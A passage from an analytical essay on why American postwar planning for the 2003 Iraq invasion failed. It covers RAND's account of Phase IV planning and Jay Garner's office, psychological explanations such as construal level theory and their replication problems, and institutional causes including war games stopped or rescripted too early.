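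Rose finds it mystifying that anyone could dismiss such a warning so cavalierly, but RAND's account makes the decision look more deliberate. McKiernan thought the Iraqi army was the greatest immediate threat. He had too few troops to defeat it and secure the country at once, so he chose to take the risk after the victory instead of during the battle. The planners also disagreed about how serious the danger was. McKiernan's choice seems defensible given the force he had. Rumsfeld and Franks's decision to give him that force is harder to defend. They made it on the assumption that order would largely maintain itself.

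The warning did persuade McKiernan to have his staff write a separate plan for Phase IV, Eclipse II, which had gone through 15 revisions by the middle of March. The last draft came out on 12 April, three days after the statue of Saddam fell in Baghdad. Central Command finished its own reconstruction plan, which included no extra troops, at the end of April. By then looters had already destroyed much of what the bombers had carefully spared.

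Eclipse II also assumed that Iraqi officials would keep local services running and that the existing legal system would help maintain order. When the staff calculated how many brigades they would need for security, they assumed that a working police force would help. They also considered only the units already available, so they could work out how to distribute those units but not whether they had enough. The planners had heeded part of the warning, but the plan they wrote in response was untested.

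The assumption about the police proved wrong at once. William Wallace, who commanded the army corps that took Baghdad, said afterwards that everybody had gone home, including the guards at the ministries and the people who ran the water plants and electricity grid. He had not foreseen that removing the top of the regime would make everything below it collapse, a possibility Peterson's group had described in February.

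### Jay Garner's office

Bush had apparently decided by October 2002 that the Defense Department should run postwar Iraq, but he did not sign the order until 20 January 2003. None of the officials RAND interviewed could explain the delay. Some guessed that naming a postwar administrator would have embarrassed American diplomats, who were still seeking support at the United Nations. The British government likewise told Parliament in 2004 that it had held back because overt planning for the aftermath would have made war look inevitable and could have seriously damaged the search for a diplomatic solution. That reason applies only to public planning and does not explain why the government could not have done more in private.

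The Pentagon gave the job of postwar planning to Jay Garner, a retired general who had led a relief operation in Iraq in 1991. It approached him on 9 January, about ten weeks before the invasion, and told him that plenty of planning had already been done and he only had to pull it together. The staff of his new Office of Reconstruction and Humanitarian Assistance spent much of their time looking for desks, telephones and more staff. Garner thought he needed at least 300 people before he left for the Gulf, but he had 151 when he left on 16 March.

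The largest body of work he could draw on was the State Department's Future of Iraq project, in which 17 groups of Iraqi exiles and American officials had studied everything from corruption to water supply. The journalist James Fallows read all of its reports, some 2,500 pages. In *Blind Into Baghdad* (Fallows, 2004), he found most of their judgments sound, especially their insistence on restoring electricity and water quickly, though he admitted that it was unfairly easy to judge them several months into the occupation. The work was uneven, however. Three of the groups never met, and the one on education produced six pages.

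RAND adds that the project was never a plan, since it set no priorities and assigned no responsibilities. It could have been the basis for one. But when Garner hired Thomas Warrick, the official who had run it, Rumsfeld told Garner to dismiss him. Garner's planners ended up knowing little about the project.

On 21 and 22 February, Garner gathered several hundred officials in Washington to review the plans. He said later that the meeting exposed "tons of problems". One was that nobody had decided who would provide security. According to Tierney, Garner briefed Bush only once before the war, nine days before it began, and neither the president nor his senior advisers asked any questions. On 14 March Rumsfeld apologised to Garner for giving him so little time, saying he had been "so engulfed in the war".

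Garner did not know the war plan. He had intended to start work in Basra, the main city of the south, as soon as the troops secured it, and he had been briefing senior officials on this for weeks. In the second week of March, McKiernan told him that most of the army would go straight to Baghdad. The military expected Garner to wait in Kuwait and follow after 120 days. His staff set up without office equipment in the Kuwait Hilton, about 45 minutes by road from McKiernan's headquarters.

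Garner went to see Franks in person to ask to enter Baghdad, and Franks let him in on 21 April. Garner's office had prepared for refugees, burning oil wells, epidemics and hunger, but none of these occurred on the scale it feared. It had also planned to put a small team of advisers at the head of each Iraqi ministry and let the civil servants carry on, but looters had destroyed the headquarters of 17 of the 23 ministries. Garner's staff had to walk around the city asking whether anyone knew somebody who worked for the government.

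All three forms of neglect occurred in this office. There was no plan for security. The plan for the south was useless because the people who wrote it did not know where the army was going. The plan for the ministries assumed, without testing it, that the ministries would still exist.

### The interim authority that vanished in May

In early March, a couple of weeks before the invasion, the administration agreed on who would govern Iraq. The Pentagon had wanted a government made up mostly of exiles, and the State Department and the CIA had replied that Iraqis would not accept one. The compromise was an Iraqi Interim Authority, which would receive some powers immediately and more over time.

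The planned Iraqi authority never came into being. On 24 April, three days after Garner reached Baghdad, Rumsfeld called to tell him that Bush would send L. Paul Bremer as his envoy. Garner had always expected to be replaced, but perhaps not so soon. Bremer landed in Baghdad on 12 May and instead set up the Coalition Provisional Authority, an occupation government that ruled by decree until June 2004.

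Tierney treats the lunch as the moment when the policy changed, and takes the suddenness of the change as a sign of how little thought had gone into the original. But Bremer told the US inspector general for Iraq reconstruction (SIGIR), whose office published *Hard Lessons* (2009), that Bush wanted to take the time "to get it right" and that the idea of a short occupation was gone by the time he was appointed. The Iraq Inquiry, Britain's official investigation of the war, quotes this alongside a memo of 8 May in which Rumsfeld argued for a long and deeply engaged occupation. The change therefore seems to have begun before the lunch, probably because of the disorder in Iraq, and the other officials who had worked on the old policy learned of it late. According to RAND, it surprised the military and the people who had taken part in the National Security Council's deliberations.

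The United States also dropped other parts of its prewar policy. The National Security Council's staff had recommended removing about 25,000 members of Saddam's Ba'ath Party from their jobs, keeping the regular army in its barracks and using its units for reconstruction. They warned that demobilising the soldiers immediately would leave hundreds of thousands of men out of work. On 23 May Bremer's authority dissolved the army. Everyone RAND asked about the dissolution and the wider purge of the party agreed that Washington had decided on both before Bremer arrived.

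By May events had overtaken the plan and it needed revising, but the administration had no plan for the occupation it was now undertaking. In a passage that the Iraq Inquiry quotes, RAND's analysts say the change left Bremer's authority "bereft of plans", because Garner's preparations had assumed a much shorter stay. They thought the change did even more harm by convincing Iraqis that the Americans had promised to hand over power and then broken their word.

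### Was leaving quickly the plan?

A more charitable reading is that Washington misjudged postwar Iraq rather than forgetting about it. On this reading, the plan was to leave, so officials had no reason to prepare for an occupation. Senior officials intended to cut the force to two divisions, between 30,000 and 40,000 troops, by the autumn of 2003, and Tierney puts the target at around 30,000 by September. Garner told his staff to work themselves out of a job within 90 days. *Hard Lessons* reports that Pentagon officials told Garner's office it did not need a detailed political strategy, because an Iraqi authority would soon be in charge.

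Rose accepts much of this. He describes the belief in a light footprint and a quick handover as a theory that failed spectacularly when the administration tried it. The theory also explains some decisions that otherwise look careless. When American troops entered Baghdad, Franks and Rumsfeld stopped the deployment of the 1st Cavalry Division and other reinforcements, which makes sense if they expected the army to go home soon.

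Some Pentagon officials went further and told RAND that the theory was never properly tried. They argued that a government of exiles could have taken over by the autumn of 2003 if other agencies had not blocked it, and that Iraqis would then have resented the Americans less. Nobody can rule this out, but the council that Bremer appointed in July, which exiles and Kurds dominated, was never popular, and many Iraqis thought its members were loyal to the occupiers. A government of exiles would probably have faced the same suspicion.

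The larger problem was that the plan to leave depended on having someone to hand the country to. The administration did not settle the form of the new government until March. It had trained a force of exiles in Hungary to fight beside the Americans, but fewer than a hundred of them deployed. It relied on Saddam's police, and on army units that were supposed to surrender intact, to keep order. It had nothing in reserve if they did not, and *Hard Lessons* found "no well-defined 'Plan B'".

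The military planned to keep adding troops after the victory until Iraq was stable, with no date for departure, while civilian leaders expected most of the force to leave within months. Franks and Rumsfeld stopped the reinforcements without consulting the staffs whose plans depended on those troops. The civilian leaders certainly hoped to leave quickly, but that hope can hardly be called the government's plan.

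The planning for postwar Iraq in 2003 produced an untested plan. Planners assumed that the fighting would have a clear end, Iraqis would welcome the troops, the ministries would keep working and local forces would keep order. RAND concluded that nobody seriously challenged these assumptions at senior levels. In *Mission Not Accomplished*, Bensahel (2006) also blamed optimistic assumptions and a lack of contingency planning, but she was the RAND study's lead author, so her paper is hardly independent evidence.

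The same government showed that it could test its assumptions when it prepared for a humanitarian disaster. An interagency team began meeting in 2002 and worked through a range of scenarios with aid organisations. It planned for as many as two million more displaced people and collected the locations of important facilities so that pilots would not bomb them. The disaster did not happen, partly because the quick war left supply networks mostly intact. Nobody made a comparable effort to consider what would happen if Baghdad had no police.

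General Eric Shinseki, the army's chief of staff, estimated that the occupation would need several hundred thousand soldiers. On 27 February 2003 Paul Wolfowitz, the deputy secretary of defense, told Congress that this was "wildly off the mark", because he found it hard to conceive that keeping the peace could take more troops than winning the war. Yet one official told RAND that Rumsfeld's office had made no estimate of its own for Phase IV, because it regarded that as a job for Central Command and the Joint Staff. Central Command had not made a systematic assessment either. Wolfowitz may have had other grounds for his confidence, but he was not relying on a better estimate.

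It is unclear whether a tested plan would have saved Iraq. RAND thinks the insurgency would have had less room to grow if troops had imposed order from the first day, but concedes that nobody can prove this. Participants in Desert Crossing assumed 400,000 troops and still thought that chaos might follow. In CBS News' *War Games In '99 Predicted Iraq Problems*, from 2006, Thomas Blanton, whose archive obtained the papers, took this as evidence against the common view that America's mistake was to send too few soldiers. If he is right, a serious look at Phase IV could have helped Bush most by giving him a reason to reconsider the invasion.

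## Why does thinking about the last phase become vague and hopeful?

The inspector general for Iraq reconstruction, whom Tierney quotes, concluded that the American government had planned for the worst case in humanitarian relief and the best case in reconstruction. Some political scientists explain this mismatch with two theories from psychology, one about how people think about far-off events and the other about how their judgement changes once they have decided to act. The evidence for the first theory has become much weaker since they adopted it.

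### Construal level theory

In construal level theory, the psychologists Yaacov Trope and Nira Liberman hold that people construe, or mentally represent, distant events by a few general features and near ones by their details. Their 2003 review article, *Temporal Construal*, traces this to ordinary experience. People usually know few details about distant events and can put off deciding about them, so they get used to thinking about such events in terms of general goals. The habit then persists even when they have the same information about a near event and a distant one.

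Suppose the cabinet of Karsk, in the invented war, is discussing the invasion of Velden. The army crosses the border next week, so the ministers talk about fuel, bridges and mud. Karsk will not ship grain through the port until next year, so they talk about an outlet to the sea. Thinking about means draws their attention to feasibility (how hard the result is to achieve), while thinking about purposes draws it to desirability (how much they value the result). So they will ask whether the army can get across the border, but mostly ask how good it would be to have the port. They may also feel surer about the port than about the border, because they have left out the details that usually make people doubt a forecast.

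Liberman and Trope tested this on students at Tel Aviv University who had to hand in two assignments for a psychology course. An assignment could be easy, with readings in Hebrew, or hard, with readings in English. Its topic could be interesting, such as romantic love, or dull, such as the history of social psychology. The students would get the materials for one assignment immediately and for the other nine weeks later, with a week to do each. They were willing to give up interest for ease in the immediate assignment but ease for interest in the later one, even though they would still have only a week to do it.

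In another study, people estimated how many hours they would spend on studying, watching television, paid work and other activities, either next week or in a week a year away. Their plans came to 67.5 hours for next week and 81.5 for the distant week. People who planned more academic work next week planned less of everything else, but this trade-off disappeared for the week a year away (the correlation went from −0.42 to 0.09). People planning a year ahead seemed to consider each activity by itself and forget that it would take time from the others. Karsk's ministers would make the same mistake if they promised the same two hundred trucks to both the army and the grain terminal.

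Trope and Liberman suggest that people may see the difficulties of a distant task clearly but give them too little weight. If so, experience will not help much, because an official who learns that occupations are harder than he thought may still give the difficulty little weight the next time.

Distance can also make the future look worse. When the researchers asked people to imagine a good or a bad day, a good day seemed better if it was a year away rather than tomorrow, but a bad day seemed worse. Distance should therefore make the aftermath of a war look better only to people who already think of it as something good, such as a country's liberation, and worse to people who think of it as a quagmire.

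### What happened when other laboratories repeated the experiments

In the best-known experiment on time and abstraction, which Liberman and Trope published in 1998, 32 participants imagined doing 19 things either tomorrow or next year and chose between two descriptions of each. For example, they could describe locking a door as "putting a key in the lock" or "securing the house". People who imagined next year chose more of the abstract descriptions. The gap between the two groups' averages, divided by the spread of individual scores (a measure psychologists call *d*), was 0.92. This means a randomly chosen person from the "next year" group would give more abstract answers than one from the "tomorrow" group about three times out of four.

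Calderon, Mac Giolla and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of Psychological Distance on Mental Abstraction*, repeated the experiment with 2,941 people as part of a project in 78 laboratories. On average, people chose 9.41 abstract descriptions for next year and 9.09 for tomorrow, a *d* of 0.08. The comparison that had come out one way three times in four now did so only about half the time. The estimate was barely distinguishable from zero, and no longer distinguishable when the researchers left out the fifth of participants who had failed a comprehension check.

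The project also tested the other kinds of distance the theory covers, with 11,775 participants in all. Distance in space and the unlikelihood of an event made no detectable difference. The researchers varied social distance by describing someone similar or dissimilar to the participant, and this had the opposite of the predicted effect. This was because the abstract descriptions sounded nicer, and people chose nicer descriptions for someone like themselves.

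Replication Index's *Construal Level Theory is Bullshit* (2022), a statistical critique on a blog, had already argued that the many significant results in this literature gave no credible evidence for the effects. *Empirical Audit of Construal Level Theory* (2025), a conference paper, had reported that 19 of 20 published studies failed when rerun with 6,513 participants in total. Small samples in the original studies are probably much of the reason. According to Calderon and colleagues, the median earlier experiment on the direct effects of distance had 70 participants, but an experiment would need nearly 5,000 to have a good chance of detecting an effect as small as the one they found.

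These results do not refute everything that Trope and Liberman reported. The 78 laboratories used one questionnaire, which covers only some of what the theory means by abstraction, and they tested only whether distance makes people think more abstractly. The argument about war depends on whether distance makes people care less about feasibility, which the coursework study measured but the laboratories did not. People might neglect the difficulty of distant tasks for some reason unrelated to abstraction. But the coursework study comes from the same 1998 article as the experiment whose effect shrank to about a tenth of its original size, and it deserves little weight until somebody repeats it on a similar scale.

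### Rapport on the invasion and its aftermath

In *The Long and Short of It* (2012), the political scientist Aaron Rapport used construal level theory to explain American assessments of postwar Iraq. He applied the theory to steps in a sequence as well as to dates, and argued that people thinking about the last step attend more to how desirable the goal is than to whether they can reach it, so they underestimate the step's costs and risks. The theory therefore predicts that leaders planning a war will be realistic about the invasion and too hopeful about what follows.

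Rapport considered several simpler explanations. The future is hard to foresee, and troops or time spent on the aftermath would have been unavailable for the fighting. The institutions had their own biases, and friction between soldiers and civilians may have led each to favour certain information and plans. He found these explanations plausible but insufficient, because they could not explain what most senior policymakers thought. Bush and Rumsfeld in particular were optimistic when they considered the late stages of the operation but not when they discussed the combat plans.

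This is a good reply to the argument from uncertainty, since someone who can't foresee the aftermath has no reason to expect it to go well. It also works against the argument from scarce resources. A shortage of troops can explain why McKiernan put off securing the country, but not why Wolfowitz thought keeping the peace would take fewer soldiers than winning the war. The reply is weaker against the argument from institutional bias, because an office that wanted a small force had a motive for believing in an easy aftermath.

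The contrast between caution and optimism may also be less sharp than Rapport's argument requires. Rumsfeld cut the planned invasion force by more than half, which does not look especially cautious. In the summer of 2002, the US military held Millennium Challenge, a $250 million exercise with more than 13,000 personnel that simulated a war with a major Middle Eastern country. Paul Van Riper, a retired marine general who commanded the enemy side, sent his orders by motorcycle messenger to avoid American surveillance and sank 16 warships with cruise missiles and suicide boats. The organisers restored the fleet, told him to turn off his air defences and changed the rules so that the Americans would win. Tierney cites this as an example of the reluctance to plan for failure, and the failure in this case came in the opening battle.

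Rapport could answer that Bush and Rumsfeld did not run the exercise, and that Rumsfeld may have cut the force after thinking hard about what it would need to beat the Iraqi army. The smaller force did win in three weeks. Still, Millennium Challenge suggests that at least part of the military was overconfident about the whole war, including the initial fighting.

### Germany, Korea and Vietnam

Studying a single war does little to separate these explanations. *Waging War, Planning Peace* (Rapport, 2015) compares Iraq with the occupation of Germany and the wars in Korea and Vietnam. The comparison is useful because noncombat work, such as governing towns and restoring services, came at different points in these wars.

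In Vietnam, the Americans were trying to win over the villages while the fighting went on. If Rapport is right, we would expect officials to have treated this as a near task and worried about how to do it. In Korea in the autumn of 1950, the Americans could not occupy the North until the army had conquered it, so we would expect officials to have thought more about the benefits of a unified country than about the difficulty of running one. In Germany, the full occupation would come only after victory, but American soldiers were already governing some towns in 1944. The occupation was an immediate job for some officials and a distant goal for others, so their assessments should have differed. In Iraq, the occupation came last for almost everyone.

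James McAllister, who has written a book on American policy towards postwar Germany, found Rapport's explanation of the varied assessments in the four cases persuasive, but he was writing an endorsement for the publisher, which is not an independent test. The variation is the most valuable part of the argument, because a general tendency towards optimism would not explain why officials were more realistic about some noncombat work than about other work. But the historian has to decide which tasks officials saw as near, and knowing which tasks they took seriously can easily influence that decision. Vietnam also shows that thinking about feasibility does not guarantee a good result.

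### Does peace seem far away?

Nir Halevy of Stanford and Yair Berson of McMaster University also used construal level theory to study how people imagine peace. *Give Peace a Chance… Eventually* (Simmons, 2022), written for Stanford's business school, describes their six experiments. The two researchers suspected that people find peace more believable when it is far off, because peace is an abstract idea and war is a concrete one.

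In the first experiment, conducted in 2019, 200 people rated their agreement with predictions, such as that Israelis and Palestinians would coexist peacefully, for either 2020 or 2050. On a scale from 1 to 7, average agreement was 2.9 for 2020 and 3.9 for 2050. This proves little, since any large change is more likely over thirty years than over one, and 3.9 is still slightly below the middle of the scale. A later experiment on the United States and Iran was more informative. People thought peace was more likely in 2030 than in 2020, but full-scale war less likely. A belief that change takes time would not by itself explain both answers.

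Halevy and Berson also invented a country called Velvetia, with two tribes, so that people could not rely on what they knew about a real conflict. They told some participants that the tribes were at war and others that they were at peace. Both groups thought change was more likely when the forecast covered twenty years instead of one, but the increase was larger among those told the tribes were at war. The researchers take this as evidence that peace feels more natural in the distant future, though Halevy says this explains only part of what they found. The participants might also have been reasoning sensibly. Few wars last twenty years and many periods of peace do, so a forecaster who knew nothing else about Velvetia could reach the same answer.

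If Halevy and Berson are right, their finding bears more on Iklé's question than on Rose's. People who think of peace as remote may see little point in working for it now, and a war can drag on as a result. But the American officials who planned the invasion of Iraq expected a peaceful country within months, so they can hardly have thought of peace as remote.

### After the decision to act

The other psychological theory is the Rubicon model of action phases, named after the river Julius Caesar crossed when he committed himself to civil war. In this model, people who have not yet decided are in a deliberative mindset and compare their options fairly objectively. Once they decide, they enter an implemental mindset and concentrate on carrying out the choice. They become more confident and less interested in reasons it might fail. The psychologists Heinz Heckhausen and Peter Gollwitzer wrote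 in 1987 that people in this state become "narrow-minded partisans of their plans of action."

Dominic Johnson and Tierney applied the model to war in 2011. It predicts that leaders who see a war as possible will consider bad outcomes and argue about alternatives. Once they see it as imminent, they will lose interest in whether the strategy will work, stop preparing for failure and concentrate on the first moves. A government should therefore plan for the aftermath before it decides to fight, or at least before its leaders feel that war is certain.

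The Rubicon model and construal level theory give opposite predictions for the last months before a war. Under construal level theory, distance makes people vague, so officials should become more realistic about the aftermath as it gets closer. Under the Rubicon model, the decision to act makes people overconfident, so officials should become less realistic as soon as they have made it. Trope and Liberman accept that people probably shift towards implementation as an event approaches, but they expect distance to matter even among people at the same stage of a decision.

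The history of Iraq planning fits the Rubicon model somewhat better. In 1999, when an invasion was a remote possibility, the participants in Zinni's exercise expected serious trouble. By 2002, when war was much closer, officials were cutting the force and expecting an easy aftermath, but these were mostly different people. Rumsfeld came to the Pentagon with a theory that small forces with advanced technology could win wars quickly, and he would probably have disliked Zinni's plan whatever his mindset. Tierney also concedes that the point at which the administration came to see the war as certain is debatable. Richard Haass, the head of policy planning at the State Department, concluded in July 2002 that Bush had decided to confront Iraq. Without a date for the decision, it is hard to say whether the overconfidence came before or after it.

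Some of the best thinking about the aftermath also came late. Peterson's group gave its warning only a month before the invasion, when almost everybody expected a war. Perhaps the implemental mindset mainly affects the people who made the decision, and planners lower down can still see the problems. If so, a government could get a realistic plan from its staff quite late and still ignore it. A plan made early may not survive until someone needs it, as happened with Desert Crossing.

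### Tierney's two causes

Tierney attributes half of the American problem to psychology and the other half to a dislike of nation-building, by which he means using the military to stabilise a country and help create a working government. Overconfidence makes leaders expect the war to go well, and the dislike of nation-building makes them believe they can and should avoid a long stay afterwards. Together these beliefs produce the idea of a liberation in which the army removes a tyrant, the people take over and the troops go home.

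He argues that the pattern might not appear if either cause were missing. Leaders who were overconfident but did not object to nation-building might have planned a large occupation and expected it to succeed. Leaders who disliked nation-building but were not overconfident might have decided not to invade, for fear of getting stuck in Iraq. This claim is more specific than saying that people are optimistic, and it explains why optimism in 2003 led to plans for a small force and a quick exit.

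Plenty of evidence shows that people overrate themselves. In one survey of a million American high school students, 70 percent rated themselves above average as leaders. As evidence of the dislike of nation-building, Tierney points out that after Vietnam the US Army decided never to fight guerrillas again and destroyed its notes on how to do it. The day before the 2000 election, Bush said he was worried about an opponent who used "nation-building" and "the military" in the same sentence. In 2002, after the overthrow of the Taliban, Afghanistan had 30 million people and only 10,000 American and 5,000 other foreign troops.

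Tierney had described Americans' dislike of nation-building in an earlier book, *How We Fight*, but several scholars disputed his account. Lebovic, Bourque and colleagues (2012), in *Roundtable, Volume III, No. 9*, asked whether the American public dislikes nation-building or merely dislikes losing. Christopher Gelpi, one of the contributors, re-examined survey data on Iraq that he had helped collect in 2004. People who defined success as a stable Iraqi government, Iraqi self-defence and normal life for Iraqis were more willing than others to keep fighting, even at the risk of more American casualties. He also noted that 56 percent of Americans had approved of the mission in Kosovo, and that about 60 percent had still supported the war in Vietnam in the spring of 1966.

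Gelpi's survey result could arise partly because supporters of the war were more likely to accept its official goals. Even so, it casts doubt on a general public aversion. It is weaker evidence against Tierney's explanation of the planning failure, because Rumsfeld and the generals wrote the plans, and there is good evidence that they disliked the job whatever the public thought.

### Does the explanation travel?

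Bruce Jentleson, another contributor to the roundtable, doubted that the dislike of nation-building is particularly American. Canada, Australia and the European countries have mostly sent peacekeepers after the fighting was largely over, and he could not think of any state inclined to build nations by making war. He also thought the aversion was largely rational, because the work is hard. If he is right, Tierney's combination of causes could occur in many countries, but would no longer explain why the United States would be worse than others.

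Britain's Iraq Inquiry recommended that governments debate and challenge every aspect of a future intervention. A post on Defence in Depth, a defence studies blog, relied on Rapport's argument to predict that governments would probably repeat the mistakes anyway. But Britain was the junior partner in the same war, so its experience adds little independent evidence.

Older wars suggest that the neglect does not require both of Tierney's causes, overconfidence and the wish to avoid nation-building. Germany's plan for its 1917 submarine campaign combined careful shipping figures with a guess about British morale. This looks like the mix of near-term precision and long-term hope that Rapport describes, and nobody in Berlin was trying to avoid nation-building. Japan in 1941, Tierney's opening example, fits his explanation less well. Japanese leaders were preparing to run an empire in Asia, and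 their doubts about winning hardly suggest overconfidence. Tierney's two causes therefore seem to describe one way that American wars end badly, and other governments' wars have ended badly for different reasons.

### How much can laboratory findings explain?

A finding about averages is a weak guide to how a handful of people think. The participants in the 78 laboratories had an average age of under 22 and typically finished the survey in about eight minutes. A president has months, a staff and intelligence reports. These resources might correct a bias that students show, or they might strengthen it if the staff learn what the president wants to hear. Even if the original 1998 result had held up, roughly one comparison in four would have gone the other way, which is a lot when the question is how Bush and Rumsfeld thought.

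It is also hard to tell what leaders thought from what they said. In February 2003, Wolfowitz told a radio interviewer that Iraqis would basically welcome the Americans as liberators. He may well have believed it, but he was defending a war that many people opposed, and an official in his position would probably have said something similar whatever he believed. Participants in a laboratory have no reason to make the distant future sound better than they expect it to be.

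Rapport's description of the Iraq planning is therefore more convincing than his explanation of it. Senior officials did judge the aftermath mostly by its attractions, but this does not prove that distance made them think abstractly. The psychology may help explain why a hopeful view comes so easily, but not why officials viewing the same aftermath from the same distance disagreed about it, as Shinseki and Wolfowitz did over the number of troops. Explaining why the plan followed Wolfowitz's view requires knowing who had the authority to decide the size of the force.

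## How do institutions and politics push the ending aside?

Donald Rumsfeld had that authority, and he used it in a government that already had reasons to focus on the battle first. An official can foresee a difficult aftermath and still neglect it if his promotion, his budget or the war he wants depends on something else. Four such pressures recur: armies prepare mainly for combat, plans assign the phases of a war to different offices, war games end too early, and an honest estimate of the aftermath helps opponents of the war.

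### Preparing for battle

In the early 1970s, the historian Russell Weigley argued in *The American Way of War* that American soldiers and politicians had nearly always sought a crushing military victory. They thought a war ended when they had destroyed the enemy's army and occupied his capital, and they expected to negotiate only afterwards. In *Toward an American Way of War* (2004), the army officer and historian Antulio Echevarria called this "more a way of battle than an actual way of war". He thought much of the description also fitted the Germans, French and British. Helmuth von Moltke, who led the Prussian general staff from 1857, accepted that statesmen chose the goals of a war but denied them any right to interfere in its operations.

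Ambitious officers have good reason to prefer the fighting. A man who worked on Phase IV told Fallows that "all the A-Team guys" wanted to be in on Phase III and that the B-team got Phase IV. The army's turn away from guerrilla war after Vietnam also affected its training and budgets. Robert Gates, who succeeded Rumsfeld as secretary of defense, said in 2007 that this turn had left the services unprepared for Somalia, Haiti, the Balkans, Afghanistan and Iraq.

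Carafano (2004), in *Post-Conflict Operations from Europe to Iraq*, gives an example from the Second World War. President Roosevelt wanted to free ships to take civil affairs staff to Europe, where they would help run the occupied areas. The Pentagon complained that this would take resources from the fighting, and the Joint Chiefs argued that the best way to prepare for the postwar period "is to end the war quickly". The argument is reasonable, since a shorter war saves lives and an army can't occupy a country it hasn't beaten, but it applies equally on every day of the war. Anyone who accepts it will therefore keep the staff waiting until the fighting no longer requires the ships.

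Armies also forget what they learn about occupation. The official report on the American occupation of the Rhineland after the First World War criticized the army for learning nothing from governing parts of Mexico, Cuba and the Philippines. The army's field regulations of 1923 then left out the Rhineland too. The army had no manual on running an occupation before 1940, and one of its planners' first steps in the next war was to retrieve the Rhineland report. In occupied Germany, the army eventually formed constabulary units better suited to police work, but soon replaced them with ordinary combat units for the Cold War.

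Some historians dispute the "way of battle" criticism. Brian Linn points out that American forces rarely fought wars of annihilation between the Civil War and the Second World War, and that officers adapted to whatever they faced (summarised in Small Wars Journal). Echevarria himself later surveyed American wars from 1775 to 2014 and found that political considerations drove them more than military ones, according to the Foreign Policy Research Institute's page on *Reconsidering the American Way of War*. But these objections are mostly about what American forces did, and an army can carry out many occupations while still writing its manuals about battles. In *The Persistence of America's Way of Battle*, Echevarria (2022) found that army doctrine still treated war as battle on a larger scale.

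The planning for Iraq fits this explanation less well, because the army asked for more troops largely for the sake of the aftermath. Based on its war games, it recommended a force of 400,000, while Rumsfeld had something closer to 75,000 in mind. Conrad Crane of the Army War College told Fallows that, judging by successful occupations, it was best "to go in real heavy and then draw down fast". The army may also have been defending its size against a secretary who wanted to shrink it. But it had a plainer motive, since even a service built for combat will think about the aftermath if it expects to be responsible for it, and the army would have to stay after the victory when the air force and navy went home.

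### Phases and handovers

Numbering the phases of a war made it easy to think that Phase IV, stabilisation, would start when Phase III, combat, was over. Douglas Feith, the under secretary of defense for policy, later admitted that officials across the administration had made a "major error" in thinking that postwar reconstruction would take place after the war. Echevarria criticises a chart in joint doctrine that presents Phase III as the most important. Opponents who know they will lose that phase, he writes, save their resistance for the later ones.

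Sam Gardiner, a retired air force colonel, noticed a practical problem with the division. An attack on a regime usually begins by cutting off the electricity, which is a Phase III decision, but the people who pump water and run hospitals in Phase IV need the electricity back. Gardiner had studied the bombing of Serbia's grid and found that the damage from even a limited attack took a long time to repair. Using only public information, he worked out which parts of Iraq's grid would be easiest to attack and quickest to repair, and briefed officials on this in early 2003. By the middle of April, war damage and looting had cut Baghdad's power supply to a fifth of its prewar level.

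Each office has an incentive to define its job so that the unpleasant work falls to another office. Carafano writes that the armed services traditionally wanted a "firewall" between soldiers' and civilians' tasks, so that the civilian tasks would not drain their resources. Lieutenant General John Yeosock, who was responsible for postwar operations in Kuwait in 1991, said he had been handed a "dripping bag of manure" that no one else wanted, and recalled receiving almost no planning help or equipment.

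The best documented loss at a handover is the Army War College's study of postwar Iraq, which listed 135 tasks. Central Command knew it lacked expertise and had asked the college for help, and its staff received the study well. But planning soon passed to Jay Garner's new office, which showed little interest in the study and started again with two months to go, so the work was lost without anyone having to reject it. Frederick Barton, who had worked on postwar efforts in Haiti and Rwanda, described the same habit to Fallows. He said that before and during the war everyone at the Pentagon was concentrating on the war, and afterwards they would say, "That's Jerry Bremer's job."

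The Clinton administration tried to train soldiers and civilians to plan together, but Chayes and Nolan (2017) report in *What Comes Next* that the effort lacked resources and lapsed. Rumsfeld's Defense Department then set up an Office of Special Plans, which worked on a new Iraqi government while State Department experts worked separately on much the same questions.

The work probably had to be divided, but that does not fully excuse the result. Tommy Franks and Garner both answered to Rumsfeld, who could have made them connect their plans. President Bush could have made the departments do the same, but in several months of interviews Fallows never heard anyone explain a step by saying the president had wanted it.

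### War games that finish too early

In 2002 the American military simulated the overthrow of the government of Nair, an invented country that combined features of Iran and Iraq. Tierney recounts that Huba Wass de Czege, a retired brigadier general who took part, objected that such games stop when American control of the important places looks like a matter of time, or when victory "seems inevitable to us (not necessarily to the enemy)". At that point a real enemy may decide that he can win by not losing, and wait for the coalition to tire. Wass de Czege thought that stopping before the players faced this problem left a blind spot about the end of campaigns.

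*As Chaos Mounts In Iraq, U.S. Army Rethinks Its Future* (Jaffe 2004) describes the army's annual war game in the spring of 2003. The American side attacked a Middle Eastern country from seven directions and seemed about to shatter its army when the game ended. The players congratulated one another. William Carter, the retired general who commanded them, said later, "We didn't understand that what we were seeing in those games wasn't victory." The game shows what the army was used to counting as a win, though it began after Saddam had fallen and so could not have misled the people who planned the invasion.

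In the 2004 game, the enemy commanders gave each unit an area and told it that it was on its own, so American strikes on their headquarters achieved little. The organisers also invited experts on the region, who said that even people who hated their government would resist an invasion. Soldiers shouted at one expert and walked out. At the end of the game, American troops held only the bases they occupied. By then the players had been reading about the insurgency in Iraq for a year, which probably changed the game as much as the new procedure did.

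Millennium Challenge, the 2002 exercise in which Paul Van Riper sank an American fleet, differs slightly because the organisers kept it going. According to Van Riper's own report, *Opposition Force Senior Mentor's Observations of Millennium Challenge 2002* (2002), the controllers set the losses by what the American side needed to continue, and ruled that he had destroyed only four ships, none of them a major warship or an amphibious ship. He also reports that on 29 July the exercise director bypassed him and began giving orders to the enemy forces, because the Americans had not yet created the conditions for a landing and the simulation had to match events that real troops were carrying out.

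The same report shows how little politics the exercise contained. Van Riper wanted to confuse the Americans about who was in charge on his side, but the controllers restrained him because they had too few civilian officials to deal with it. Six neighbouring states sided with the Americans almost overnight, with little visible diplomacy. The simulated news never challenged American policy, so the players didn't have to consider what the public would think. The organisers had computer models for missiles but nothing comparable for allies or voters, who heavily influence how wars end.

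The organisers had a reasonable case for refloating the fleet, because they had already assembled the troops and wanted to practise the rest of the operation. The U.S. Naval Institute's *World Naval Developments War Game Raises Questions* (2002) noted disagreement about whether the organisers had scripted the outcome, and Van Riper was not neutral. But the exercise's official purpose was to assess a concept called rapid decisive operations, and an exercise whose controllers decide the result can train people without showing that the plan works.

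### The political cost of an honest estimate

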